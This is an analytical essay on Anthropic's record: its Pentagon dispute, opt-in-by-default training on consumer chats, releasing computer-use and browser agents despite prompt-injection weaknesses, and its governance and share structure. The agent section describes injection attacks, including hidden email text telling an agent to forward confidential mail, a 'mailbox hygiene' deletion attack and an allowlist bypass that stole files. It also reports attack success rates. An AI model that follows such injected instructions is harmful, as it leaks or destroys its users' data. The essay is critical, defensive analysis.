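Those totals come from Anthropic, which was asking courts for relief and had an incentive to describe the harm as severe. The harm is also hard to see in its results, since revenue grew quickly in both of the next two quarters. Revenue may well have grown faster without the dispute. But the risk the company accepted in February matters more for judging its sincerity than the outcome does.

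The refusal also had a commercial benefit. The Intercept called the dispute "a killer marketing advantage", because it made Anthropic look more principled than OpenAI and Google. In his Pentagon memo, Michael accused the company of using the negotiations for its own public relations. Lin ruled that the government could not punish Anthropic for speaking publicly, but this does not settle why it spoke. Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in a long essay and a newspaper interview during the talks. Giving in might also have hurt Anthropic's business, since it competes for researchers who care about these issues.

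Publicity is still a poor explanation for the whole episode. Amodei negotiated privately for almost three months, offered to hand the work over quietly to a competitor, went on negotiating after the president had attacked him, and apologised for the memo that would have pleased his supporters most. A company that mainly wanted attention could have got it more cheaply than by fighting the government over billions of dollars. The refusal is therefore a strong candidate for a costly signal, an act that an insincere company would find too expensive to imitate. It is also the clearest counterexample to the claim that Anthropic's principles were only ever marketing, because on that theory the company should have given way once its principles put serious money at risk.

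Anthropic's record before the refusal looks more like gradual drift. In 2024 it presented its government work as intelligence analysis that might help prevent wars. Less than two years later it allowed offensive cyber operations and had agreed to give up most of its remaining restrictions. It is hard to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, because it made these changes fairly openly and had never said it would stay out of military work. People who took "safety" to mean keeping AI away from warfare misread the company, but its warnings about dangerous AI made that an easy mistake.

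Amodei has not encouraged anyone to make it since. In his March statement, he wrote that Anthropic and the Pentagon agreed on far more than they disagreed about. When Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, a spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company remained focused on working productively with the government on national security.

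## Training on consumer chats by default

Amodei objected to mass surveillance partly because AI can combine scattered records into a picture of someone's life. Anthropic also holds revealing records, since people tell Claude about their health, work and relationships. Until August 2025, it did not train its models on ordinary users' chats unless they agreed. It then asked them all for permission, on a screen where the switch allowing training was already on. It is hard to call this a broken promise, because Anthropic gave notice and applied the change only to new or resumed chats, but the company gave up a protection that had set it apart from its rivals.

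### What changed in August 2025

Under the old terms, Anthropic kept consumer chats for 30 days by default. It had announced this period in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* around the time it opened Claude to users in the European Union. It did not train on chats unless users submitted feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The German technology site heise noted in *Opt-out required* that this had set Anthropic apart from its competitors.

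On August 28, 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, Anthropic announced that it would use consumers' chats to improve its models if they allowed it. The change covered the Free plan and the paid Pro and Max plans, including use of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, from those accounts. It did not cover customers on commercial terms, such as businesses, governments and schools, or developers who connect their own software to Claude through its API.

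If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their chats for up to five years, about sixty times as long as the earlier 30-day period, which still applies to users who refuse. According to heise, Anthropic explained that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago and that consistent data over long periods makes models more predictable. That is a reason to keep data for about two years, but not obviously for five.

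Old chats stay out of training unless the user resumes them. Under Anthropic's current terms, the data it may use includes "the entire related conversation", so adding one line to an old chat probably makes all of it available for training. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but cannot remove what a model has already learned from it.

Existing users originally had until September 28 to decide, but Anthropic's announcement now lists October 8 as the deadline. After the deadline, they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude. New users chose when they signed up.

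### The consent screen

*Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* described the pop-up window where existing users made the choice. It had a large heading announcing updated consumer terms and a big black "Accept" button. A switch below the button, in smaller print, allowed Anthropic to train on the user's chats and coding sessions and was already set to "On". Users could also click "Not now" to put off the decision until the deadline, according to ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default*.

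One click on "Accept" therefore accepted the new terms, which was required to keep using Claude, and also allowed training, which was optional. A user in a hurry was much more likely to allow training by accident than to refuse it by accident.

Regulators have warned about such designs. Under European data protection law, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent, and the EU's highest court applied that rule to website cookies in its 2019 Planet49 judgment. In its guidance for social media platforms, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, uses the term "deceptive snugness" for settings that start at the most intrusive option and rely on people leaving them there. In the United States, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advised companies in 2022 to avoid default settings that lead them to collect or use data in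 ways consumers do not expect.

None of this is a ruling against Anthropic, and European law does not always require consent. A company can rely on a "legitimate interest" in using personal data if people's rights do not outweigh it and they can object. Anthropic cited a legitimate interest in ensuring that AI "has a positive impact on society", according to Wheeler (2025), *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, published by Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. If that is the legal basis for the training, the rule on pre-ticked boxes may not apply.

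Anthropic also avoided the practice the FTC criticised most directly. In 2024 the agency warned that a company might be acting unfairly or deceptively if it started using people's data to train AI and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms. Anthropic announced its change publicly, emailed users and exempted old chats that they did not resume.

Still, the company described the screen as giving users a choice, and the layout probably kept many from noticing it. Anthropic could easily have built a fairer version, with the switch off by default or with equally prominent yes and no buttons.

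### What opting out does not cover

Turning the switch off does not keep every chat out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (March 16, 2026) lists two important exceptions.

If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it, even if the user has refused training. It first separates the feedback from the user's ID, such as an email address, but people often identify themselves in what they write. Someone who refused training may not expect a complaint about one bad answer to include the earlier conversation.

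The other exception is chats that Anthropic flags for safety review. The company may use these to better detect violations of its rules, including by training models for its Safeguards team, which works on preventing misuse. This exception is easier to defend, because a person using Claude for fraud could otherwise keep the evidence out of the company's detection systems by opting out. But automated systems also flag innocent conversations, and users cannot opt out of having those used either.

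Some of the terms favour users. Anthropic does not use "incognito" chats to improve Claude, even if the switch is on. It also excludes the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies them into the conversation. It does include data from Claude for Chrome, a version of Claude that works in the web browser.

### Fable, and what business customers got

In June 2026 Anthropic also tightened the terms for some business customers. Many had zero data retention, under which the company does not keep their prompts or Claude's answers. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic said that from June 9 it would require 30 days' retention for its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their chats.

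The safety reason the company gave is that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question, hoping one gets through. Checking each request separately and then deleting it would miss the pattern. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can look at those that automated systems flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

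Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, still found the rule hard to accept. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system the company had designed with more than 100 of them. Customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems check for signs of serious misuse and warn the customer's staff, without requiring review by Anthropic employees. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the change to pushback from enterprises.

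The system reached public beta in November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Anthropic does not use this data to train models or classifiers, the automated filters that detect misuse. The 30-day rule is still the default, and Anthropic offers temporary zero retention with Fable only to eligible customers, according to its *Covered Models*.

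Anthropic has treated businesses and consumers very differently. It announced a new system for businesses about three months after imposing a 30-day rule that they disliked, while consumers got a five-year retention period and a training switch already set to "On". The obvious explanation is bargaining power, since a bank can take a large contract elsewhere. Anthropic wrote in its September announcement that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". A consumer who clicked "Accept" without noticing the switch has not given explicit permission in any ordinary sense.

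The business system also makes the safety case for the consumer terms look weaker. *Anthropic will start training its AI on your chats* reports that when Business Insider asked about the five-year retention period, a spokesperson pointed to a passage saying that longer retention helped improve the classifiers. Yet Anthropic considers 30 days enough to look for misuse of its most dangerous models, and it does so without training classifiers on the data of customers in the new system.

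Watching for an attack takes recent data, while building a better filter takes many examples, including harmless ones to reduce false alarms. Consumer chats can help provide these examples. But Anthropic can already use flagged chats for this work regardless of the user's setting, so much of what the switch adds is ordinary conversation that also makes Claude a better product.

### The enzyme dispute

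In September 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and a group of biologists tested what the company's assurances about training data mean. On September 23, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced a finding from its new biology laboratory. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA data for 21 hours and flagged a repeating pattern around a known enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

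Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's finding matched his team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report. He said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its findings, but it had regularly used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it.

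In a reply quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. It also said it knew of no earlier published work describing the system.

The first statement would be surprising if it applied to every Claude model, because Anthropic had been asking consumers for permission to train on their chats for more than a year, and its terms also allowed it to train on feedback. Anthropic was answering a question about one discovery, so it more plausibly meant the version of Claude that did the search. The statement could well be true of that version, since new models take a long time to develop and Anthropic may not yet have used the chats it began collecting in 2025. But the published accounts of the reply do not name the version.

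The statement also does not cover later models. Mestre told the Times he was concerned that his team's information "was used to train future versions of the models". The published accounts leave out the details that determine whether Anthropic may use it. If the team had a commercial account, the company's terms exclude its chats from training by default. For consumer accounts, it depends on the scientists' settings, whether they rated any answers, and when they wrote the chats. Mestre said they had known of the repeats for more than a year, so some of the relevant chats may predate the new terms and would be exempt unless somebody resumed them.

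There is little evidence that Claude learned of the pattern from the Copenhagen chats. Other scientists had already described the enzyme itself, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said many researchers knew about such systems. Agents searching a DNA database could have found the pattern there.

Anthropic could settle more of the question by naming the model and saying what user data, if any, went into it. Mestre said he would stop using Claude anyway, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). Before August 2025, the company could have answered most such suspicions by pointing to its general policy. Now the answer depends on the plan, the setting, the date and the model, and users can check only the first three.

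### Reasons, rivals and the meaning of safety

Anthropic said in its 2025 announcement that data from consumer chats would make its models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and its safety systems more accurate. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, the company referred it to the announcement (Loizos, 2025, *Anthropic users face a new choice*). heise attributed the change to intense competition, since real conversations show developers which answers people find useful. EMARKETER likewise described an industry scrambling for training data.

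The new terms were typical of the industry. Wheeler wrote that the change put Anthropic alongside other major AI providers that train on users' data unless those users opt out. OpenAI already did this with ordinary ChatGPT accounts, so a user who left Claude in protest might not have found better terms elsewhere.

But this is the reverse of the race to the top. Anthropic had a stricter rule than its rivals, one that customers could easily understand. According to the company's theory, that should have pushed the rivals to match it. Instead, Anthropic adopted their standard. One case does not refute the theory, which may work better for reliability and security, where business customers can see the effects of a failure. It does show that Anthropic will not always keep a higher standard when the rest of the industry profits from a lower one.

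Defenders can reply that Anthropic never meant safety to include privacy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy concerns catastrophes, and training on a user's holiday plans does not make one more likely. This is a correct reading of the policy, but it also fits the complaint by the AI Now Institute's Heidy Khlaaf that the company defines safety too narrowly. The reply is also awkward for Anthropic because the company told users that by taking part they would "help us improve model safety". Having given safety as a reason to share the data, it can't easily claim that the way it asked for the data has nothing to do with safety.

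This is a rewritten commitment, one of the four kinds of gap. The new terms require less of Anthropic. The company announced them openly but presented the choice in a way that favoured itself. It could still ask consumers again with the switch initially set to "Off". Fewer people would probably agree, and the difference would roughly show how much of the current consent comes from the layout.

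## Releasing agents with known security weaknesses

People who let Claude operate their computers risk losing data to strangers, who can hide instructions in a web page or an email and trick Claude into following them. Anthropic knew about this weakness, called prompt injection, when it released its first computer-using model in October 2024, and it warned customers. It has since published detailed measurements and greatly improved its defences. But when it widened access in 2025, it relied on a test that made those defences look far stronger than they later proved against better attackers.

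### Why prompt injection is hard to rule out

If a misleading web page fools a chatbot, the user gets a bad answer and may notice. An agent also opens files and pages, then clicks, types, sends or deletes, often while logged in to the user's accounts. In an example Anthropic gave in November 2025, a user asks an agent to draft replies to meeting requests, and one of the emails contains an instruction in white text that the user cannot see but the agent reads. The instruction is to forward confidential messages to an outside address before writing the drafts, which are all the user sees.

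Most software keeps commands and data apart. A spreadsheet can store the words "delete everything" in a cell without deleting anything. A language model has no such separation, because it receives its developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of every page it opens as one stream of text. It has to infer from wording and context which instructions to follow. Developers can label the parts and train the model to ignore instructions in some of them, but training doesn't guarantee that it will. They also can't train it to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want an agent to act on what it reads, for example by doing the tasks listed in a manager's email.

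OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### From a developers' beta to every paid plan

In October 2024 Anthropic released a public beta of computer use for developers, which let Claude view screenshots, move the cursor and type. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* named prompt injection as a concern and told users to take precautions, but did not report how often attacks succeeded. Willison (2024) quoted the recommended precautions, which included running Claude on a separate virtual machine and limiting its access to sensitive data, steps a professional developer could follow. Claude was also not capable of much, scoring 14.9% on a test of computer tasks on which people usually score 70% to 75%.

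Anthropic argued that it was better to introduce computer use while its models still needed only the ASL-2 safeguards of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could then deal with any safety problems before the stakes were high, instead of first adding the capability to a much more dangerous model. This is a good reason to release a weak agent early to people who know the risks, but it is less relevant to how quickly Anthropic should offer stronger agents to everyone else. The policy did not prevent the release because it addresses catastrophic risks, which do not include the theft of a user's emails.

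The next product, a browser extension for consumers, let Claude read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. In August 2025, Anthropic invited 1,000 subscribers on its expensive Max plan to try it. This time the company published attack figures, in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. In its tests of 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded without the new defences and 11.2% with them. In one attack that worked before the new defences, an email asked for deletions in the name of "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking.

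Anthropic blocked Claude from some risky types of sites, such as financial services, and had it ask users before making purchases or taking other high-risk actions. It advised users to avoid sites with legal, medical or other sensitive information. It wrote that it wanted to learn how to get attack success rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release, but did not name a figure.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining how releasing such a product without complete protection could be a good idea. He also pointed out that the figure applied to an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend. Users who approved Claude's actions themselves would presumably have stopped some of the attacks. But the pilot announcement also reported that Anthropic's older computer use product, which developers had been using for ten months, did worse in the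 tests than the new extension.

Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November 2025, three months after the pilot began. With a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and better defences, it measured a 1.4% success rate for prompt injection attacks. It still called prompt injection "far from a solved problem" and wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, an agent that reads, edits and creates files on the user's computer. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that it was at first a research preview for Max subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic described it as a more approachable form of Claude Code for work other than programming, and many of its users would therefore know little about computer security.

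Cowork limits the internet addresses to which its agent can send data, to make it harder for a hijacked agent to pass files to an attacker. Within days of Cowork's release, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated an attack that bypassed this limit and stole a user's files, as Willison (2026) reported on January 14. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the weakness had already appeared in Claude Code, and quotes researchers who warned that such agents increasingly handle sensitive files alongside untrusted material that the user never checks.

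PromptArmor demonstrated an attack rather than reporting a real theft, but its finding is in one way more damaging to Anthropic than a high attack rate. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to injected instructions, but a company can close a gap in a list of permitted addresses without solving that problem, because the gap is an ordinary software flaw. Anthropic launched a new product with a weakness that had already appeared in an older one.

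In the summer of 2026, about a year after the pilot, Anthropic extended its browser agent to every paid plan. According to *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the company adds each new successful attack to a library, which it uses to train later models and the detectors that protect them. Those detectors, which it calls probes, scan web content before Claude acts on it. A second program compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. With these defences in place, the default is now for Claude to approve actions it judges safe, though users can switch this off. Anthropic had previously treated acting without step-by-step approval as an experimental mode and advised against using it.

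### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic's tests differ in who attacks, how often and against which defences, so the percentages below don't form a single trend.

| Published | What Anthropic tested | Test | Success without added defences | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 cases in autonomous mode | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 in Chrome | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | 1.4% |
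| Summer 2026 | Opus 4.5 again, with the defences of November 2025 | Attacks by professional testers | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 in the browser | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 3.7% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 in the browser | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 2.6% | 0% |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 writing code | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each, strengthened attacker | 56.9% | 12.8% |

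Each figure is the share of attacks that made the agent do what the attacker wanted. Most web pages contain no attack, so a 1% rate does not mean that one task in a hundred ends in theft.

The two results for Opus 4.5 show how much the success rate of attacks depends on the attacker. When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it reported a rate of 1.4%, measured with an automated attacker. Attacks from professional testers succeeded 16.7% of the time against the strongest defences of that period, hardly less often than against the model alone. Some of those attacks may not have existed in November 2025. But Anthropic wrote in the same announcement as the 1.4% figure that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks, so it had good reason to suspect that 1.4% was too low.

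Gray Swan, an AI security company, tests coding agents with an automated attacker called Shade. It trains Shade on 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer ones. Anthropic reported in its September system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Fable 5.1 that an older version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5, while a stronger version succeeded in 90.9%. Probes reduced the stronger version's success rate to 18.2%.

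Anthropic called the stronger test highly permissive, since the attacker had practised on the exact scenarios and had 200 tries at each. Real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may expose them. These are fair reasons not to treat 90.9% as the risk to an ordinary programmer. The 0% for Fable 5.1 in the browser doesn't show how the product would withstand attacks designed for it, because testers reused attacks they had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7.

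The September tests also showed that one safeguard can weaken another. When Anthropic's filters flag a request as possible help with hacking, they can send it from Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a breach. This comparison may make Fable 5.1 look safer than it is, because the filters may have sent the most dangerous attacks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it was working on how the filters interact.

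Later models have mostly held these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reported that the model roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that the cheap Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's best models against adaptive attackers. It was weaker than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, mainly when using a graphical interface.

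Rivals' models do worse on that kind of benchmark. Gray Swan built the benchmark with British and American government testing bodies, using attacks that people had submitted in public competitions. In the September version, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1, even without Anthropic's special injection defences. The figure for the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was 9.2%, and for most others it was between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, but Gray Swan ran the tests. The results are good evidence that someone who is going to use an agent anyway is safer with Claude.

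### One per cent, a hundred times

An attacker can try more than once, so a low success rate per attempt can still be dangerous. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that a hundred attempts all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, as Gray Swan's earlier results for Opus 4.5 show. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have been about 38% after ten (1 − 0.953<sup>10</sup>) and more than 99% after a hundred.

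The attempts share a model, a set of defences and often a task, so whatever stopped the first one will often stop the next. Some situations are also much easier to attack than others. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on graphical screens in July, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, an average of 0.54%. All the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where the rate was 7.5%. The average therefore understates the risk for a user whose work resembles that scenario.

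Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the danger. Attackers learn from their failures, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. Once a message works, the attacker can send it to thousands of people who use the same agent. If attempts were independent, there would be a scattering of victims, but a real attack might fail for months and then succeed against many people at once.

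Single-attempt figures overstate how well defences work against a persistent attacker. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 that attacks on a graphical system succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. Anthropic published these figures less than a month after it launched Cowork. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, so the risk depended heavily on what the agent was doing.

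### Whether a warning is enough

Anthropic knew this gap was a risk, accepted it, and disclosed it. It is hard to accuse the company of hiding the danger, since its critics took most of their figures from its own publications. It also kept publishing as its results became less favorable, and it made the much harder coding test its main benchmark instead of keeping the old one, on which its models looked nearly safe. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the card for its November model again has a section on prompt injection. These disclosures help customers compare products and put some pressure on rivals to publish their own results.

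Anthropic also argues that it learns things from real use that it cannot learn from laboratory tests, because it cannot reproduce every site people visit or everything they ask for. The improvement since 2025 makes this plausible. But the company's library of attacks comes from its own automated attackers and outside testers as well as from monitoring real use, and it has not published how much each contributed. Professional testers supplied the attacks that exposed the weakness of its 2025 defences, and they could have done so before the wider release. A victim may never notice a successful attack, which also limits what the company can learn from customers.

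The staged release did protect people, since only 1,000 users had the extension when its measured rate was 11.2%, and Anthropic took about a year to offer it generally. But how cautious the release was also depended on the condition for moving to the next stage. Anthropic's condition was "much closer to zero", with no figure or type of attacker specified, so it could decide for itself when it had met the condition.

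Warnings work best when people can act on them. A developer can put an agent on a separate machine, but someone using Cowork to sort receipts cannot see hidden text and may not recognise an injection even after it has changed what Claude does. The advice to keep agents away from sensitive information is also hard to follow, because email contains medical results, bank notices and contracts. Much of that information concerns other people, who never read a warning or chose to use Claude.

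Anthropic has partly addressed this problem with newer defences that check pages and actions automatically, so users don't have to judge every step. These defences protect people better than advice does, but Anthropic introduced them after it had already sold consumers earlier versions that came with the advice.

Critics also suspect that competition determined the release dates, and for the browser agent they have a reasonable case. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* described the launch as a step into the "AI browser wars", and *Anthropic's auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* noted that Google had added its Gemini model to Chrome in the preceding months. Anthropic wrote that other companies' browser agents made its work "especially urgent". It meant that someone had to solve the security problem, but it could have studied that problem and published its findings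 without selling its own browser agent.

The Stack's *Anthropic's new AI model can control your computer* quotes Anthropic calling Claude 3.5 Sonnet the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta. A company that releases an agent first, with a weakness it cannot fix, gives its rivals a reason to hurry theirs. In 2024, Anthropic helped start the race to release these agents, though competition may explain why it kept up in 2025.

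## Who can hold the company to its mission

Anthropic's own leaders decided when its agents were secure enough to sell, just as they had decided to drop the promise to pause. The company offers two legal safeguards against letting profit determine such decisions. It is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of its board. Both give directors more freedom to put safety first, but neither lets outsiders force them to do so. Since the stock market listing, the trust has also needed the founders' consent to fill the seat that gives it a majority.

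### Who can enforce the public purpose

Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, whose law allows only stockholders to sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's public purpose. In a listed company, the plaintiffs must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the listing price of $83, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could therefore bring a case, but someone harmed by a Claude model would have to rely on other laws, which might give them a claim.

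A stockholder who did sue would probably lose. Delaware law treats directors as having done their duty if their decision was informed, they had no conflict of interest, and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could have approved the decision. Releasing a risky model that rivals were about to match would probably pass that test, and so would delaying it. Stockholders also profit from releases, so they are unlikely to sue over one.

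There is little precedent. The publicly traded public benefit corporations that the Associated Press names, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than Anthropic.

Delaware also requires these companies to report to stockholders on their public purpose at least every two years, and Anthropic has promised to do so annually. In its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Anthropic assesses itself against five goals, ranging from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits with everyone, and the trust adds a closing commentary. Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But most of her examples are useful things people have done with Claude, such as tracking an Ebola outbreak. These benefits are real, but counting them as progress towards the mission would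 mean counting much of the company's ordinary business as well.

### The trust and its directors

The trust has seats for five trustees, who hold no Anthropic stock. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic, and each serves a one-year term. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, points out that the founders helped select the first trustees. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes him calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

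Four of the seats are filled. Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its members know a lot about running institutions in a crisis, but they would depend on others to tell them whether a model was dangerous.

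The fifth seat became vacant in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that he favoured the company while he was a trustee. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, and that is harder to guarantee if they can later take well-paid jobs there.

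The trust gained its power over the board in stages. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for it to elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. By spring 2026 the board had seven seats, and the trust had filled four of them:

- Jay Kreps, co-founder of the data company Confluent
- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix
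- Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis

When Narasimhan joined in April, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. That majority lasted about a month, until Kreps resigned in May. His seat was still empty on October 7, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, entitled to break most ties. The trust had the right to fill the seat but went more than four months without the majority that was supposed to be its main power.

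The listing reduced the number of directors the trust elects by itself from four, by loops's account, to three. Stockholders still elect three, so neither side has four votes without the seventh director. The trust nominates the seventh, but the Associated Press reports that appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

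This changes a commitment Anthropic made in 2023, when it promised in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trust would ultimately select and remove a majority of the board. Anthropic disclosed the new condition in its filing, but on the prospectus cover it indicated the condition only with the word "generally," stating that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove most directors.

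### The founders' controlling share

For most of Anthropic's history, its founders had no special voting rights. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the company planned to give them some, to help protect them from pressure from outside shareholders. The October prospectus set out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
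|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few specified matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects the trust's directors | No |

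Class F is a single share. Issuing more stock cannot dilute it, and its votes decide who fills the three board seats that stockholders elect. In the prospectus, Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the public's votes. While all seven founders remain, any four of them can therefore control the share.

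Founder control ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. That control has no fixed expiry date and doesn't depend on how much stock the founders own. Each founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price, and could give away 98% of them without losing a say in the Class F vote.

The trust has no expiry date, but others can change its terms. Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough supermajority of stockholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent, on the grounds that the trust was an experiment. Mowshowitz reads the new structure as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees vote with them. On that reading, the employees' Class E votes are an important protection for the trust. Many employees joined because of the mission, but most presumably also own stock that gains value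 when Claude sells well.

Outside shareholders have much less power to defend the trust. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, found that they can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold at least 10% of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep that much throughout the case. Even if those shares made up only half of a company worth $1.5 trillion, 10% of them would cost $75 billion. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have separate rights to enforce the agreement.

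The trust's terms are now public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, noted on October 22 that nobody had disclosed its rules. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later, more than three years after it began citing the trust as a safeguard.

### Delaying a model, or releasing one

Suppose a new model would earn billions of dollars, and Anthropic's safety staff want three more months to test it. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally decide whether to wait. Both are founders with a say over the Class F share. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave such decisions to the board. But the board chooses and oversees the chief executive, so a majority of directors could insist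 on their view.

If the trust's three directors and the seventh director wanted the delay and the founders didn't, the delay would stand under the company's formal rules. The founders could replace the three directors whom stockholders elect, but they would still lose four to three. They cannot remove the trust's directors. They can apparently block the seventh director's removal but not order it. Public shareholders have too few votes to change the outcome, Amazon and Google have none on such questions, and a lawsuit would probably fail. The founders' remaining option would be to persuade employees to help them change the trust's powers, which would take time.

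In practice, a board's legal powers may count for little if the staff side with the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 because of what an independent review later found was a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety. He was back four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Anthropic's share structure would protect its directors from investors, but not from employees threatening to leave with a popular founder.

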